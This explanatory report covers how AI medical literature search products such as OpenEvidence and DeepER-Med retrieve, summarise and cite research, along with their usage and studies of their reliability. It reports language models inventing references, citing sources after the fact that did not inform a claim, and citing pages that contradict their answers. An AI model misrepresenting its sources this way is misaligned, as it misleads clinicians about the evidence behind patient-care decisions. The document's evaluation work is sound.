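# Safety and reliability of medical literature search products that summarise articles with language models

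## What these products do and who uses them

Several companies sell or give away search products that answer clinicians' medical questions in prose. The clinician types a question in ordinary language, and the product searches a collection of medical text. A large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next) then summarises the results, usually with links to the sources. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The best-known product in the United States is OpenEvidence. UpToDate Expert AI, from Wolters Kluwer, adds a language model to a reference work that doctors have used for decades. Doctors, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists use these products for point-of-care questions, which come up while they are looking after a patient, such as which antibiotic to choose, what dose to give someone with failing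 kidneys, or whether a new drug interacts with one the patient already takes.

Suppose a doctor asks what dose of a blood thinner suits an 82-year-old with kidney disease, and the product answers with a number and cites a journal article. The article may not exist, or it may give a different number. It may give the same number but base it on a weak study, or on a good study of people twenty years younger. The dose may be plainly unsafe. Even if it is correct, a busy doctor may have no practical way to tell. People use the word "reliable" to cover all of these problems, but a product can do well on one and badly on another.

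### How clinicians looked things up before

Until recently, a doctor with a clinical question could search the research literature directly, most often through PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's free index of biomedical articles. Doing this properly means choosing keywords, skimming a long list of abstracts, obtaining the few articles that look relevant (many require subscriptions), judging the quality of each study, and working out what the studies show together. Adam Rodman, a physician at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that such a search used to take two hours and now takes 15 seconds. PubMed also grows by over a million publications a year, according to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors.

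It was quicker to use a reference work. UpToDate, which dates from 1992, consists of topic reviews that physicians write, referee and revise as new studies appear. Contrary Research reports that more than 3 million health professionals read it. DynaMed, a cheaper competitor from EBSCO, offers similar content in bullet points and puts more weight on grading the evidence. In both, someone with medical training has read the studies before a user looks up a question, and every reader of a page sees the same text.

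When a clinician asks a question, the program selects articles and writes a summary, which the clinician reads instead of the articles. In *OpenEvidence*, Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), two librarians in Toronto, asked OpenEvidence's long-report mode, DeepConsult, about cervical screening guidelines for women aged 18 to 30 on 15 April 2026 and again from the same account on 13 May. The April report had 13 references and the May report had 23. UpToDate's top article on the subject had 74, dating back to 1984, and listed its authors and their disclosures, which OpenEvidence did not provide. About half of OpenEvidence's references came from the past two years, compared with 22% of UpToDate's. This comparison covers only one question, and a longer reference list does not prove that an answer is better. Still, a hospital that wants to know what its doctors read last month can look up an UpToDate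 page, but it cannot rely on OpenEvidence to repeat an earlier answer.

### Evidence, and how researchers judge it

Evidence-based medicine means basing decisions about patients on the best available research, together with the clinician's experience and what the patient wants. It includes a rough ranking of types of study. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to a treatment or a comparison group by chance, so that the groups are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. In an observational study, researchers follow people who did and did not get the treatment in ordinary care. Because doctors have reasons for what they prescribe, these groups may differ in other ways. If doctors tend to give a new drug to their fitter patients, those patients will do better whether or not the drug works, a distortion called confounding. Trials therefore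 rank above observational studies. Systematic reviews rank above single trials because reviewers gather every study that meets rules fixed in advance, and often pool the results.

The ranking is only a starting point. A careless review of poor trials is weaker evidence than one large, well-run trial. Trials tend to leave out very old and very sick people, and they are usually too small and too short to detect rare harms, so observational data are the best evidence available for some questions.

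Clinicians learn to divide a question into four parts: population, intervention, control and outcome. For example, "Is apixaban any good?" becomes "In adults over 75 with atrial fibrillation (population), does apixaban (intervention) prevent more strokes (outcome) than warfarin (control)?" Clinicians can use these parts as search terms and to check whether a study fits the question, since an article can match on the drug, comparison and outcome but concern the wrong patients.

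Two more ideas come from study design, and they matter for testing the products themselves. Blinding means keeping people from knowing which treatment, or which system, they are dealing with, so that their expectations cannot colour the result. In a blinded comparison of search products, the raters mark answers without being told which product wrote which. Inter-rater agreement is how far different raters give the same answer the same mark. Raw agreement can flatter, because raters who call nearly everything "safe" will agree most of the time by luck. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

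$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share to expect by chance. Take two doctors who each mark 90 of 100 answers as safe, and who agree on 88 of the 100. By chance alone they would agree on 82 (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is 0.06 divided by 0.18, or about 0.33. An agreement of 88% sounds excellent. A kappa of 0.33 means that the two doctors have rather different ideas of what an unsafe answer looks like.

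### What an answer can rest on

It is most useful to group these products by the sources they use to answer questions. OpenEvidence and Vera Health, a smaller rival, both write answers from articles they retrieve for each question. Gleeson (2026), in *Vera Health secures $28.5M series A for AI-driven clinical search engine*, reports that Vera Health's platform scans more than 60 million publications, guidelines, consensus statements and drug labels. This approach draws on a wide range of sources and can in principle include a trial published last week. However, the summaries are produced without an editor, so their reliability depends on the search finding the right studies and the language model summarising them correctly.

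UpToDate Expert AI answers from UpToDate's own text. It launched for paying subscribers in September 2025, according to a product comparison by Vera Health, a competitor. Physicians have already weighed the studies behind the text, so the language model only has to find the right passage and restate it. It can still restate the passage badly, and it will have no good passage to use if the editors have not covered a question or added a new trial.

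ChatRWD, from the company Atropos Health, accepts the same kind of typed question but answers it by running a new analysis of patient records. Findings drawn from routine records are called real-world evidence. The case for using them is clearest with complicated patients. Truveta, which also sells analysis of health records, gives the example of a 72-year-old with diabetes, chronic kidney disease, atrial fibrillation and a new cancer, about whom a doctor can learn much less from published evidence than they would like. The physician who wrote Truveta's piece wants one tool to provide both published and real-world evidence. Truveta has a commercial interest in this argument, but the gap it describes is real. Analyses of records are still observational studies and are subject to confounding.

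The field around these products is crowded:

- AMBOSS, a study aid and reference for doctors, has an assistant called LiSA that directs users to its sources.
- DynaMed's publisher has added generative features through a version called DynaMedex.
- Glass Health concentrates on diagnosis: a physician enters a case and gets back a list of possible conditions and a plan for tests.
- Doximity, a professional network for physicians, bought a start-up that summarises medical literature.
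- Abridge, which makes software that writes up patient visits, is adding decision support.

OpenAI entered the market in spring 2026 with ChatGPT for Clinicians, which makes it harder to distinguish specialised products from general-purpose language models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude. Many clinicians ask the general-purpose models their medical questions.

Academic groups also build their own tools, some of which differ in what they show with an answer. Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, describe FD-SCoPE, which answers clinicians' questions using the tables of trials in systematic reviews. It shows the database query, the trials it selected and the rule it used to derive each answer, and experts can correct it.

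### OpenEvidence as a business

Daniel Nadler and Zachary Ziegler founded OpenEvidence in 2021, according to Contrary Research, or in 2022, according to Stenlund (2026) in *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*. Nadler had earlier sold Kensho, a financial-data company, to S&P Global, and Ziegler was a doctoral student in machine learning at Harvard. The company went through a Mayo Clinic programme for start-ups in 2023. *OpenEvidence*, a short and admiring review in a library journal by Philip and Kurian (2026), dates the product's release to the same year. Martyniuk and McNeil note that Nadler has described the product as a search engine and not an "answer engine". That description is generous, because the screen shows a written summary first and the reference list after it.

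Hospitals normally buy software through a purchasing department, but OpenEvidence bypassed that process by giving its app directly to doctors. The app is free to any verified US physician, and advertisers fund it. The advertisements appear during the roughly five-second wait for a reply, and many come from drug companies, according to *Have a thorny medical question?*, a New York Times report reprinted by the Miami Herald in June 2026. The report also says that, according to the company, physicians see advertisements on 5% of their questions. OpenEvidence states that its advertising and answering systems are unconnected.

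The business model has made money quickly. Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, puts annualised revenue at about $300 million and the company's valuation in September 2026 at $15 billion, up from $12 billion in January. By comparison, Sacra estimates UpToDate's 2025 revenue at about $690 million, roughly 80% of it from institutions. An individual UpToDate subscription costs $579 a year, according to Martyniuk and McNeil's comparison.

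These products also depend on content licences, because much of the best medical research sits behind subscriptions and a product cannot summarise text that it has no right to retrieve. Martyniuk and McNeil found that by April 2026 OpenEvidence had agreements with the New England Journal of Medicine; the JAMA Network (the journals of the American Medical Association); the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, whose cancer guidelines are standard in the United States; the publisher Wiley; and Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews.

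Hospitals have begun to adopt products that their staff already use. When executives at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, met OpenEvidence's leaders in 2025, they learned that a third of their 9,000 doctors were regular users. In March 2026 Mount Sinai announced a link to the product from inside the patient record, without giving the company access to patient data. Since 3 December 2026, any US hospital or health system has been able to build the product into its electronic records at no charge, Hughes (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*. OpenEvidence withdrew from the European Union in spring 2026, according to Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026), an Austrian medical news report.

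### Who asks, and what they ask

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians in January and February. Over 80% said they used AI in their work, and nearly 40% used it for summaries of research and standards of care, 26 percentage points more than in 2024. These figures are self-reported, and the question covered all AI tools, not only literature search products.

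Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published much better data on one product, OpenEvidence, in JAMA on 15 October 2026. They analysed the usage records of 952,008 verified US clinicians, who sent about 271 million queries between January 2024 and June 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes the work as federally funded and led by researchers at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital. Three of the authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses its content to the company (Jeannot, 2026, *OpenEvidence*). These ties would be a serious concern in a study of the answers' accuracy, but they matter less for a count of users. However, outsiders cannot easily repeat the count because the records belong to the company.

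Monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265 in June 2026. The growth rate means little because the starting figure is so small, but the final figure is remarkable for a product this new. Average queries per user rose from 18.0 to 39.5 a month, and Jeannot reports that 90% of users return from one month to the next. Multiplying users by queries per user gives about 28 million queries for June, close to the 30 million the company had given the New York Times for a month that spring.

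Physicians made up 556,200 of the users, or 58.4%, and sent 63.5% of the queries. The company says that more than half of US physicians are regular users, but the study supports a slightly weaker claim because it counts anyone who used the product during those 30 months. By Contrary Research's 2023 workforce figures, the 556,200 physicians equal roughly half of all those active, or about two-thirds of the 851,000 who care for patients directly. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants used the product more heavily, sending 44.5 queries per active month compared with 37.1 for physicians.

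To compare groups of physicians, the researchers calculated a use ratio, which sets a group's share of use against its share of the workforce. A ratio of 1 means that the group uses the product exactly as much as its size would predict. Yesil (2026), in *950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions*, lists these values:

| Group of physicians | Use ratio |
|---|---|
| Within ten years of graduation | 2.54 |
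| Residents and fellows (doctors in training) | 1.84 |
| Oncology and haematology | 2.00 |
| Internal medicine | 1.88 |
| Family medicine | 1.80 |
| Radiology | 0.24 |
| Orthopaedics | 0.24 |
| Ophthalmology | 0.23 |

The product's main users are younger doctors and doctors in specialties where much of the work is choosing drugs. Orthopaedic and eye surgeons have less use for it.

The researchers had a language model sort queries by clinical purpose and topic. Gesund.at reports that 38.8 million queries were classified, about one in seven of the total. Of these, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions. Treatment and management made up 33.1% of queries, drug information 14.1% and diagnosis 13.9%. Yesil lists the automated sorting as one of the study's limitations, and the categories do overlap, since a question about the right dose for a particular patient could go under treatment or drug information.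 But no plausible amount of mislabelling would make diagnosis the main use. *MedArena* (2026) found a similar pattern in a separate sample. Clinicians in this project put their own questions to competing language models and choose the answer they prefer. Only a third of the questions were about medical knowledge and evidence, and most of the rest concerned treatment decisions, communication with patients, and paperwork.

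Jeannot observes that most published evaluations of medical AI concern diagnosis or questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, so the most common real use is also among the least tested. The JAMA study does not fill that gap, because Patel and colleagues measured use and did not check whether the answers were right, whether they changed what clinicians did, or whether patients fared better.

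Questions outside the asker's own specialty made up 35% of queries from oncologists and 88% from emergency physicians, with other specialties in between. Part of the emergency figure is probably an artefact of labelling, since emergency doctors routinely treat heart attacks, broken wrists and overdoses, each of which can be classed under another specialty. The 35% for oncologists is harder to explain this way. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) points out that outside help is most useful on questions outside a clinician's own field, where the clinician is also least able to recognise a wrong answer.

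## How a question becomes an answer with citations

A language model's training stops at some date, and the model keeps no record of which article a fact came from. Engineers address both problems by adding retrieval, which supplies newer text that the answer can cite. A product of this kind typically rewrites the user's question, searches a collection, ranks the results, chooses passages, writes the answer, and attaches citations. Errors can occur at any of these steps. Later steps can catch some of them, but cannot detect an article that the search never returned.

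### What OpenEvidence has disclosed

The companies that sell these products do not publish their designs. In January 2026, while announcing a funding round, OpenEvidence described a central "conductor" program that sends each question to one of several language models, each specialised in a branch of medicine. The company said it trains only on medical journals and medical data. In September it released three models that differ mainly in how much they search, according to Healthtech Analytics' *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. Osler, the new default, answers in under five seconds. Sackett takes about 30 seconds because it runs more rounds of searches, and it may ask the clinician to clarify the question. Snow takes about five minutes and produces a full report for complicated cases. A fourth model, Darwin, is a preview for research partners. In Sequoia Capital's *The AI Product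 Going Viral With Doctors*, a podcast from one of the company's investors, Nadler argued that smaller models trained on peer-reviewed literature outperform large general ones in medicine.

Most of this concerns the language models. It does not cover how the product finds passages, how it weighs a guideline against a trial, whether it reads whole articles or only abstracts, or how it attaches a citation to a sentence. Someone would need those details to predict the product's mistakes.

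Outsiders have reasonably inferred that OpenEvidence uses retrieval-augmented generation. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, call it "a retrieval-augmented clinical AI tool", and *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of early evaluations, describes retrieval-augmented generation on curated sources. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* gives the collection's size as over 35 million publications. The Netter Library at Quinnipiac University also classes the product as retrieval-augmented generation, but when its librarians compared it with UpToDate, they entered "Unknown" for how current OpenEvidence's sources are.

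The general description is almost certainly right, since the product shows a new reference list for each question and the company describes rounds of searching. But it doesn't show whether each sentence was drawn from the article it cites. A model trained on journals could produce a sentence from its training data and cite an article that the search happened to return, and the result would look the same on the screen.

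### From the question to a set of passages

*DeepER-Med* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of a system built mainly at the US National Library of Medicine, which helps in following a question from start to finish. The system uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to plan and interpret, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write. It is for research questions and takes about as long as OpenAI's Deep Research, so it is closer to Snow than to Osler.

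A clinician's question often makes a poor search query. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems. A long patient history can bury the important clue under peripheral detail, while a very short question may lack the context needed to find the right evidence. A language model can rewrite the question before the search begins. In DeepER-Med, GPT-4o breaks it into sub-questions that run from basic concepts to harder relationships. For "What are the earliest imaging features of macular telangiectasia type 2?" (a disease of the central retina), the system first identifies the relevant imaging methods, then looks up what each one shows, and then works out which signs come first. On 500 questions from PubMedQA, a set of research questions with the answers yes, no or maybe, DeepER-Med got 79.2% right with sub-questions and 74.4%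 without them.

Rewriting can also remove important details from the question. If "on dialysis" is lost, every later step can work perfectly and still produce an answer for a different patient. A later step can catch this only if it has the original wording to compare against. DeepER-Med therefore treats the background in the user's question as a constraint when it narrows down the evidence near the end. Expert reviewers still found some answers that did not fit the constraints in the question. Wang and colleagues also warn that searching in several rounds can make an early misreading worse, because each round builds on the one before.

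Keyword search, one of the two main kinds of search, looks for the words of the question in the text. A standard method, BM25, scores a passage higher when it contains more of those words, and gives rare words more weight. Keyword search is good at finding an unusual drug name, but a search for "heart attack" can miss an article that uses only "myocardial infarction".

Embedding search tries to match meaning. A program called an encoder turns every passage into a vector, a list of numbers, having learned from examples to give related texts similar vectors. It does the same to the question, and the search returns the passages whose vectors point in the most similar direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector $q$ and the passage's vector $d$:

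$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

A similarity score near 1 means the embeddings of the question and the passage are very close. MedCPT, an encoder trained on records of PubMed searches, was the most common choice in the 29 papers on medical retrieval that Kim and colleagues surveyed. Embedding search handles synonyms, but a passage can be close in meaning to a question without answering it. For example, a trial of a drug in children will be very close in meaning to a question about the same drug in adults.

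DeepER-Med takes search terms from a third source, a knowledge graph, which is a database that links diseases, drugs and genes by named relations. When a sub-question concerns a relationship, such as which genes affect a disease, the system first looks up the sub-question's terms in the graph. It then adds the linked terms to its queries and sends the queries to PubMed, to the full-text archive PubMed Central and to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of trials.

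If the search misses an article, ranking cannot promote it, and the writing model has no information that a better study exists unless it retained some from training. Another round of searching might find the article. Otherwise, the answer will read as smoothly as a complete one, and nothing in the reference list will show the clinician that a study is missing.

The opposite error, returning text on the wrong subject, is easier to catch in principle. Kim and colleagues put the question "Is poison ivy contagious between people?" to a system whose collection included Wikipedia, and the search returned text about Poison Ivy, the DC Comics character, and a 1992 film of the same name. A reader would have discarded these passages, but the language model, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B, wrote an answer describing the fictional character. A purely medical collection would have avoided this mistake, though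 medicine has many ambiguous terms of its own.

A search can return far more text than a model can use well, so the system ranks the results and keeps the top few. Articles are usually split into passages before they enter the collection, so a passage may give a dose while the sentence limiting it to patients with healthy kidneys is in the next one. Similarity scores also don't measure the quality of a study. DeepER-Med has a separate appraisal step that screens evidence for relevance, strength and quality of method, and users can set preferences about what to include. The writing model cannot recover a strong passage that fell below the cut, though it can still ignore a weak one that got through. Wang and colleagues report that older, highly cited studies sometimes overshadowed more recent findings, perhaps partly because the system looks up citation data for each article. This is a serious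 error in medicine because guidelines change.

### From the passages to a cited answer

The language model now receives the question and the chosen passages and uses them to write a draft answer. It can misread a passage, rely on an irrelevant one, overlook a relevant one, or use what it learned in training instead. Checking the draft against the passages can catch a wrong number, but it will not detect relevant evidence that the passages leave out.

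DeepER-Med rechecks the evidence for each sub-question before Gemini writes a short answer and a longer report. If the search has found no good evidence, the system lets Gemini answer from its training data, but keeps the text only if it can then find support in a database. In one test, Wang and colleagues had the system check 520 hypotheses from published research. It retrieved 96.5% of the original studies, yet judged 8.7% of the true hypotheses to be false. Missing studies probably explain fewer than half of those errors. In the rest, the system had the right article but drew the wrong conclusion.

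A system can attach citations while it writes or afterwards. In the first approach, each passage has a number, and the model puts that number beside any statement it takes from the passage. In the second, the model writes first, and a further step looks for an article to match each finished sentence. This can produce a good reference for a claim that came from somewhere else. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) cites an experiment by Wallat and colleagues that distinguished whether a cited passage supports a claim from whether the model actually drew the claim from that passage. On one open model, up to 57% of citations were justifications after the fact, but the researchers had altered the documents to provoke this behaviour, so the figure should not be read as a normal rate. Citing during writing can also link a claim to the wrong passage, since the model can write the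 wrong number.

DeepER-Med takes the details of each reference directly from PubMed or ClinicalTrials.gov instead of having a language model write them. This is a strong defence against fabricated citations, but it does not prevent misattributed claims, because a sentence can still cite a real article that does not support it. Researchers need separate measures for misattribution, and in ordinary use the only check after this step is the clinician opening the article.

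To test the whole system, eleven experts wrote 100 questions and compared DeepER-Med's answers with those from OpenAI Deep Research, OpenEvidence and Google's AI Mode. Each expert rated the answers to their own questions without knowing which system had produced them. They marked DeepER-Med's answer as highly accurate in 77 cases, against 69 for the best competitor, and its references as highly relevant in 81, against 59. All eleven experts are co-authors of the paper, and Wang and colleagues had rearranged every answer into DeepER-Med's own format, which helped with the blinding but may have favoured DeepER-Med. Only 24 of the questions were clinical, while 54 concerned basic biology. The result is encouraging for the design but is fairly weak evidence about which product a doctor should use.

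Wang and colleagues also tried the system on eight cancer cases that a hospital's specialist board had already discussed. Its conclusions agreed with the board's in seven cases, though the clinicians thought the evidence was incomplete in three of the eight.

### Measuring the search

An answer can be right because the model already knew the facts, even if the search returned nothing useful. Anyone who wants to know whether the search works therefore has to score the passages separately. Kim and colleagues did this by starting from an expert's answer and listing the statements that any correct answer must contain. A passage counts as relevant if it fully or partly supports at least one of them. This is a stricter test than being on the right topic. For the top $k$ passages, the three measures are:

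$$\text{precision at } k = \frac{\text{relevant passages in the top } k}{k}$$

$$\text{miss at } k = \frac{\text{questions with no relevant passage in the top } k}{\text{all questions}}$$

$$\text{coverage at } k = \frac{\text{necessary statements supported by the top } k}{\text{all necessary statements}}$$

Suppose a correct answer about the 82-year-old with kidney disease who needs a blood thinner must contain five statements: the usual dose, the reduced dose, and the age, weight and kidney function limits at which the reduced dose applies. The search returns 16 passages, of which 4 are relevant, so precision at 16 is 4/16, or 0.25. Together, the four relevant passages support both doses and the age limit, so coverage is 3/5, or 0.6. The question does not count as a miss because the search returned at least one relevant passage. If 3 out of 10 questions had returned no relevant passages,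 miss at 16 would be 0.3.

Coverage usually matters more for safety than precision. Twelve useless passages do no harm if the model ignores them, but in this example the search missed the limit for kidney function, and the patient has kidney disease. High precision would not have helped if all the relevant passages had repeated the usual dose.

### What retrieval did to the answers

In November 2025, a Yale-led team (Kim et al.) published the largest expert evaluation of these steps. They used 100 questions that patients had sent to an online consultation service and 100 written in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered every question with and without retrieval, producing 800 answers. The retrieval system used MedCPT to search PubMed articles, Wikipedia, 18 textbooks, clinical guidelines and StatPearls (a library of teaching articles), and passed the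 top 16 passages to the model.

Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 separate judgements. They checked whether each passage supported each necessary statement, which passages the models had cited, whether each statement in an answer was true, and whether the answer included everything it should. The search results were poor:

| Measure at 16 passages | All questions | Patient questions | Exam-style questions |
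|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.217 | 0.281 | 0.153 |
| Miss | 31% | 25% | 37% |
| Coverage | 0.328 | 0.400 | 0.256 |

On average, about 3.5 of the 16 passages were relevant, and for nearly a third of the questions none were. Results were worse for the exam-style questions, probably because they include a detailed patient history, as many real clinical questions do.

The models were also bad at choosing among the passages they received. GPT-4o gave 4.9 references per answer, of which 1.8 were relevant passages and 2.6 were irrelevant ones. It generated the rest itself instead of taking them from the search. Such self-generated references made up 10% of GPT-4o's citations and 38% of Llama's. The researchers could not confirm the existence of 13% of GPT-4o's self-generated references and 77% of Llama's. These figures imply that about 1% of all GPT-4o's citations and 29% of Llama's were untraceable,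 even though both systems had real references available.

Retrieval did not improve the answers. With it, the share of answers free of factual errors fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The share of individual statements that were true fell by less than two percentage points for both models. Answers also became slightly less complete, and the share of necessary statements that Llama covered fell by 5.4 percentage points.

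These differences are small. GPT-4o's six-point drop amounts to 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately about what was true (0.51 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, allows for chance). A plain version of retrieval brought no benefit on these questions, but this is not enough to conclude that retrieval makes medical answers worse in general. Both models are also old, and a commercial product with better sources and more careful filtering could do much better. But the ways retrieval went wrong do not depend much on the age of the model.

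The model can take a number from the wrong context. Kim and colleagues asked, "What is the safest amount of Advil to take at one time?" With retrieval, GPT-4o replied that 400 mg was the safest dose. Several of the retrieved studies had used 400 mg as a standard adult dose to compare formulations or study safety, but that did not make it the safest amount. In another case, GPT-4o had correctly called a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL normal. After retrieval it called the same level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 that did not apply to the patient. Both errors would be hard to spot because the cited source does contain the number.

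Retrieved text can also change how the model interprets the question. When asked how long "this year's flu" usually lasts, both models gave the length of the illness if they answered without retrieval. With retrieval, they gave the length of the flu season, because the search had returned articles on past epidemics.

Retrieval can also distract a model. When given 16 passages to read, GPT-4o and Llama left out some facts that they had supplied from memory. When a relevant passage was available and GPT-4o cited it, its coverage of necessary statements rose from 68.2% without retrieval to 71.7% with it. When GPT-4o did not cite the available passage, coverage fell from 65.3% to 60.6%. Llama's coverage fell most, from 51.3% to 44.8%, when the search had found nothing to support a statement.

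Retrieval can do more harm to a model that already answers well without it. Without retrieval, GPT-4o scored 92.2% on MedQA, a set of exam questions, and plain retrieval lowered that score however many passages the researchers supplied.

Kim and colleagues tried two fixes. First, they had the model write a draft answer with its reasoning and searched on that text instead of the original question, which raised the estimated share of relevant passages from 13% to 32%. Second, they added a filter to remove irrelevant passages before the writing step. GPT-4o, used as the filter without special training, also removed about two-thirds of the relevant passages, while a version of Llama trained on 3,200 expert judgements kept about two-thirds of them.

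The two repairs together raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12 points on one exam set and 8.2 on a harder one. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same two sets but did not improve on three others where it already scored well. Replacing the search method did not consistently improve accuracy. If commercial products do better than the plain system, steps like these are a likely reason, but nobody outside the companies can check this without published designs.

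### Snippets and whole pages

Exam questions put retrieval at a disadvantage because they mostly test settled knowledge, while retrieval should help most with facts that changed after the model's training ended. Walters and colleagues at Imperial College London tested this in October 2026, using 225 facts that had changed since February 2026. The facts covered six subjects: US drug labels (62), company finance (52), sports transfers (47), deaths of well-known people (43), changes of senior company officers (13) and classifications of chemicals as carcinogens (8).

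The researchers tested seven model configurations: GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models; GLM-5.3-Flash; gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b; gemma-4-31b with and without extended reasoning; and qwen3-8b. None is a medical search product. In the main comparison, every model received the same ten search results for a given fact, each with a title, an address and a snippet, the few lines of text that a search engine shows under a link. The models could open the pages, and the researchers made sure the list always included the page with the current fact.

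When the models had to judge whether a claim was accurate, search raised every model's share of correct answers by 27 to 42 percentage points. This fits with the exam results. Retrieval is most useful when the model's stored knowledge is out of date, as when a doctor asks about last month's change to a drug label. It adds little and can introduce errors on topics the model already has right, such as the textbook signs of appendicitis.

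However, the models often answered without opening any pages. When they relied only on search snippets, 6.4% of the answers Walters and colleagues graded had an unfaithful citation, meaning that the cited page contradicted the answer, compared with 2.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. The shares of out-of-date answers were 6.4% and 1.3%, respectively. An unfaithful citation is worse than an ordinary unsupported claim because the source addresses the point and gives a different answer.

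Part of that gap may reflect which models answer from snippets. The smallest model, qwen3-8b, did so in 76% of episodes and had the most unfaithful citations overall, while Luna did so in 10% and had the fewest. Pooling all seven configurations therefore mixes the effect of relying on snippets with the effect of using a weaker model.

A more direct experiment suggests that models accept fewer false claims when they read the source. Walters and colleagues gave three models 50 out-of-date claims about athletes' clubs. When gemma-4-31b had to find the relevant page in the search results, it accepted 14 of the 50 claims, all without opening a page. When the researchers put the same page in its prompt, it accepted none. gpt-oss-20b accepted 11 of 47 claims when it had to find the page and 1 of 50 when the page was in its prompt.

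The search setup also affects how much a model reads. Luna answered from snippets in 10% of episodes with the researchers' search tool, but in 54% with OpenAI's. A hospital therefore cannot predict from a test of a language model how a product built on that model will behave.

Even with the page in its prompt, qwen3-8b accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can estimate the model's leading answer at each layer. When qwen3-8b failed, the new club led at first in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few. The page influenced the calculation, but too weakly to override what the model had learned in training.

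Sports accounted for many of the worst results, so the headline percentages should not be applied to medicine. The snippets contained the current club for 72% of sports transfers, but they contained the current information in only 5 of 62 drug-label cases (8%), because a new warning usually sits deep inside a long document. A model that reads only the snippets will almost never see the change, and has to answer from memory or guess. A licence for a journal's full text prevents this only if the product reads the relevant part of the article before it answers.

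## Whether the cited article exists

A fabricated citation refers to an article that does not exist. Two other faults can look much the same in a reference list. A product can cite a real article with wrong details, such as the page numbers of another paper. It can also correctly cite a real article that is irrelevant to the question. If the answer about the 82-year-old's blood thinner cites a study of the same drug in rats, the doctor can find and read the study, but it won't help with the dose.

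The wrong details are often identifiers, such as the DOI, a permanent code that a publisher assigns to an article, or the PubMed ID, the number of the article's record in PubMed. A doctor who has the wrong PubMed ID but the right title can still find the article by searching for the title, but a search for an invented article finds nothing, and the doctor can't easily tell whether the article is imaginary or the search was poor.

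Researchers usually separate these faults by looking references up. For an audit published in *The Lancet*, researchers searched PubMed, Google Scholar and two other databases for references cited in biomedical papers. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, they counted a reference as fabricated if no database held it, and as an error if they found the article but the identifier led elsewhere. Their automated system had a precision of 91%, so roughly one in eleven of the references it flagged was a false positive.

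Some references could be classed either as invented or as real articles cited with wrong details. Nature (2026) describes one whose title resembled that of a preprint that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac had posted in 2021 and never formally published. The citation gave the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. A checker who relies on Google Scholar alone could also accept a non-existent article, because Google Scholar creates records for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay traced one non-existent work to citations in papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

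### Why language models invent references

References are easy to imitate because they list surnames, a title, a journal, a year and some numbers in a fixed order. A language model has learned from millions of examples which names and phrases tend to occur together. If a user asks for sources and the model cannot search, it produces likely words, as it does for any other sentence. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, distinguishes chatbots from search engines in this way, explaining that a chatbot without search assembles a plausible reference from patterns in its training data.

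When a language model writes a reference to a famous trial that thousands of papers cite, the words it predicts as most likely are usually correct. The details of an obscure study may appear only once in its training data, or never, and the model fills the gaps with fragments of other references. Identifiers such as PubMed IDs are especially difficult because the model can't work out the digits from the study's subject.

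Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, measured how the accuracy of model-written references varies with an article's fame. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and lead authors of 931 papers in four fields and asked for full references. The models got 92.7% of the details right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy on page numbers fell from 93.2% for the highly cited papers to 41.4% for the recent ones. Of the four fields, medicine had the lowest overall accuracy, at 77.7%.

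All three models had web search and used it for 97.4% of the papers, but only 50.9% of the references were correct in every detail. Searching evidently isn't enough if the model still writes out the reference itself, because it can leave details out or mix the search results with details it learned imperfectly in training. Omission was the most common fault, with 10.1% of details missing, compared with 1.8% invented and 1.0% taken from a different paper or the wrong version of the right one.

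Rao and Callison-Burch then had an ordinary program fetch the official record of each paper and asked the model to correct its first attempt against that record. The share of fully correct references rose to 78.3%, and the revision rarely made a correct detail wrong (0.8%). This happened more often (4.8%) when the model searched and revised in a single stage.

A medical search product can protect against made-up references by printing every reference from a database record instead of having the model write it, as DeepER-Med does. This protection is lost if the product also lets the model add its own references. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o added a tenth of its citations this way.

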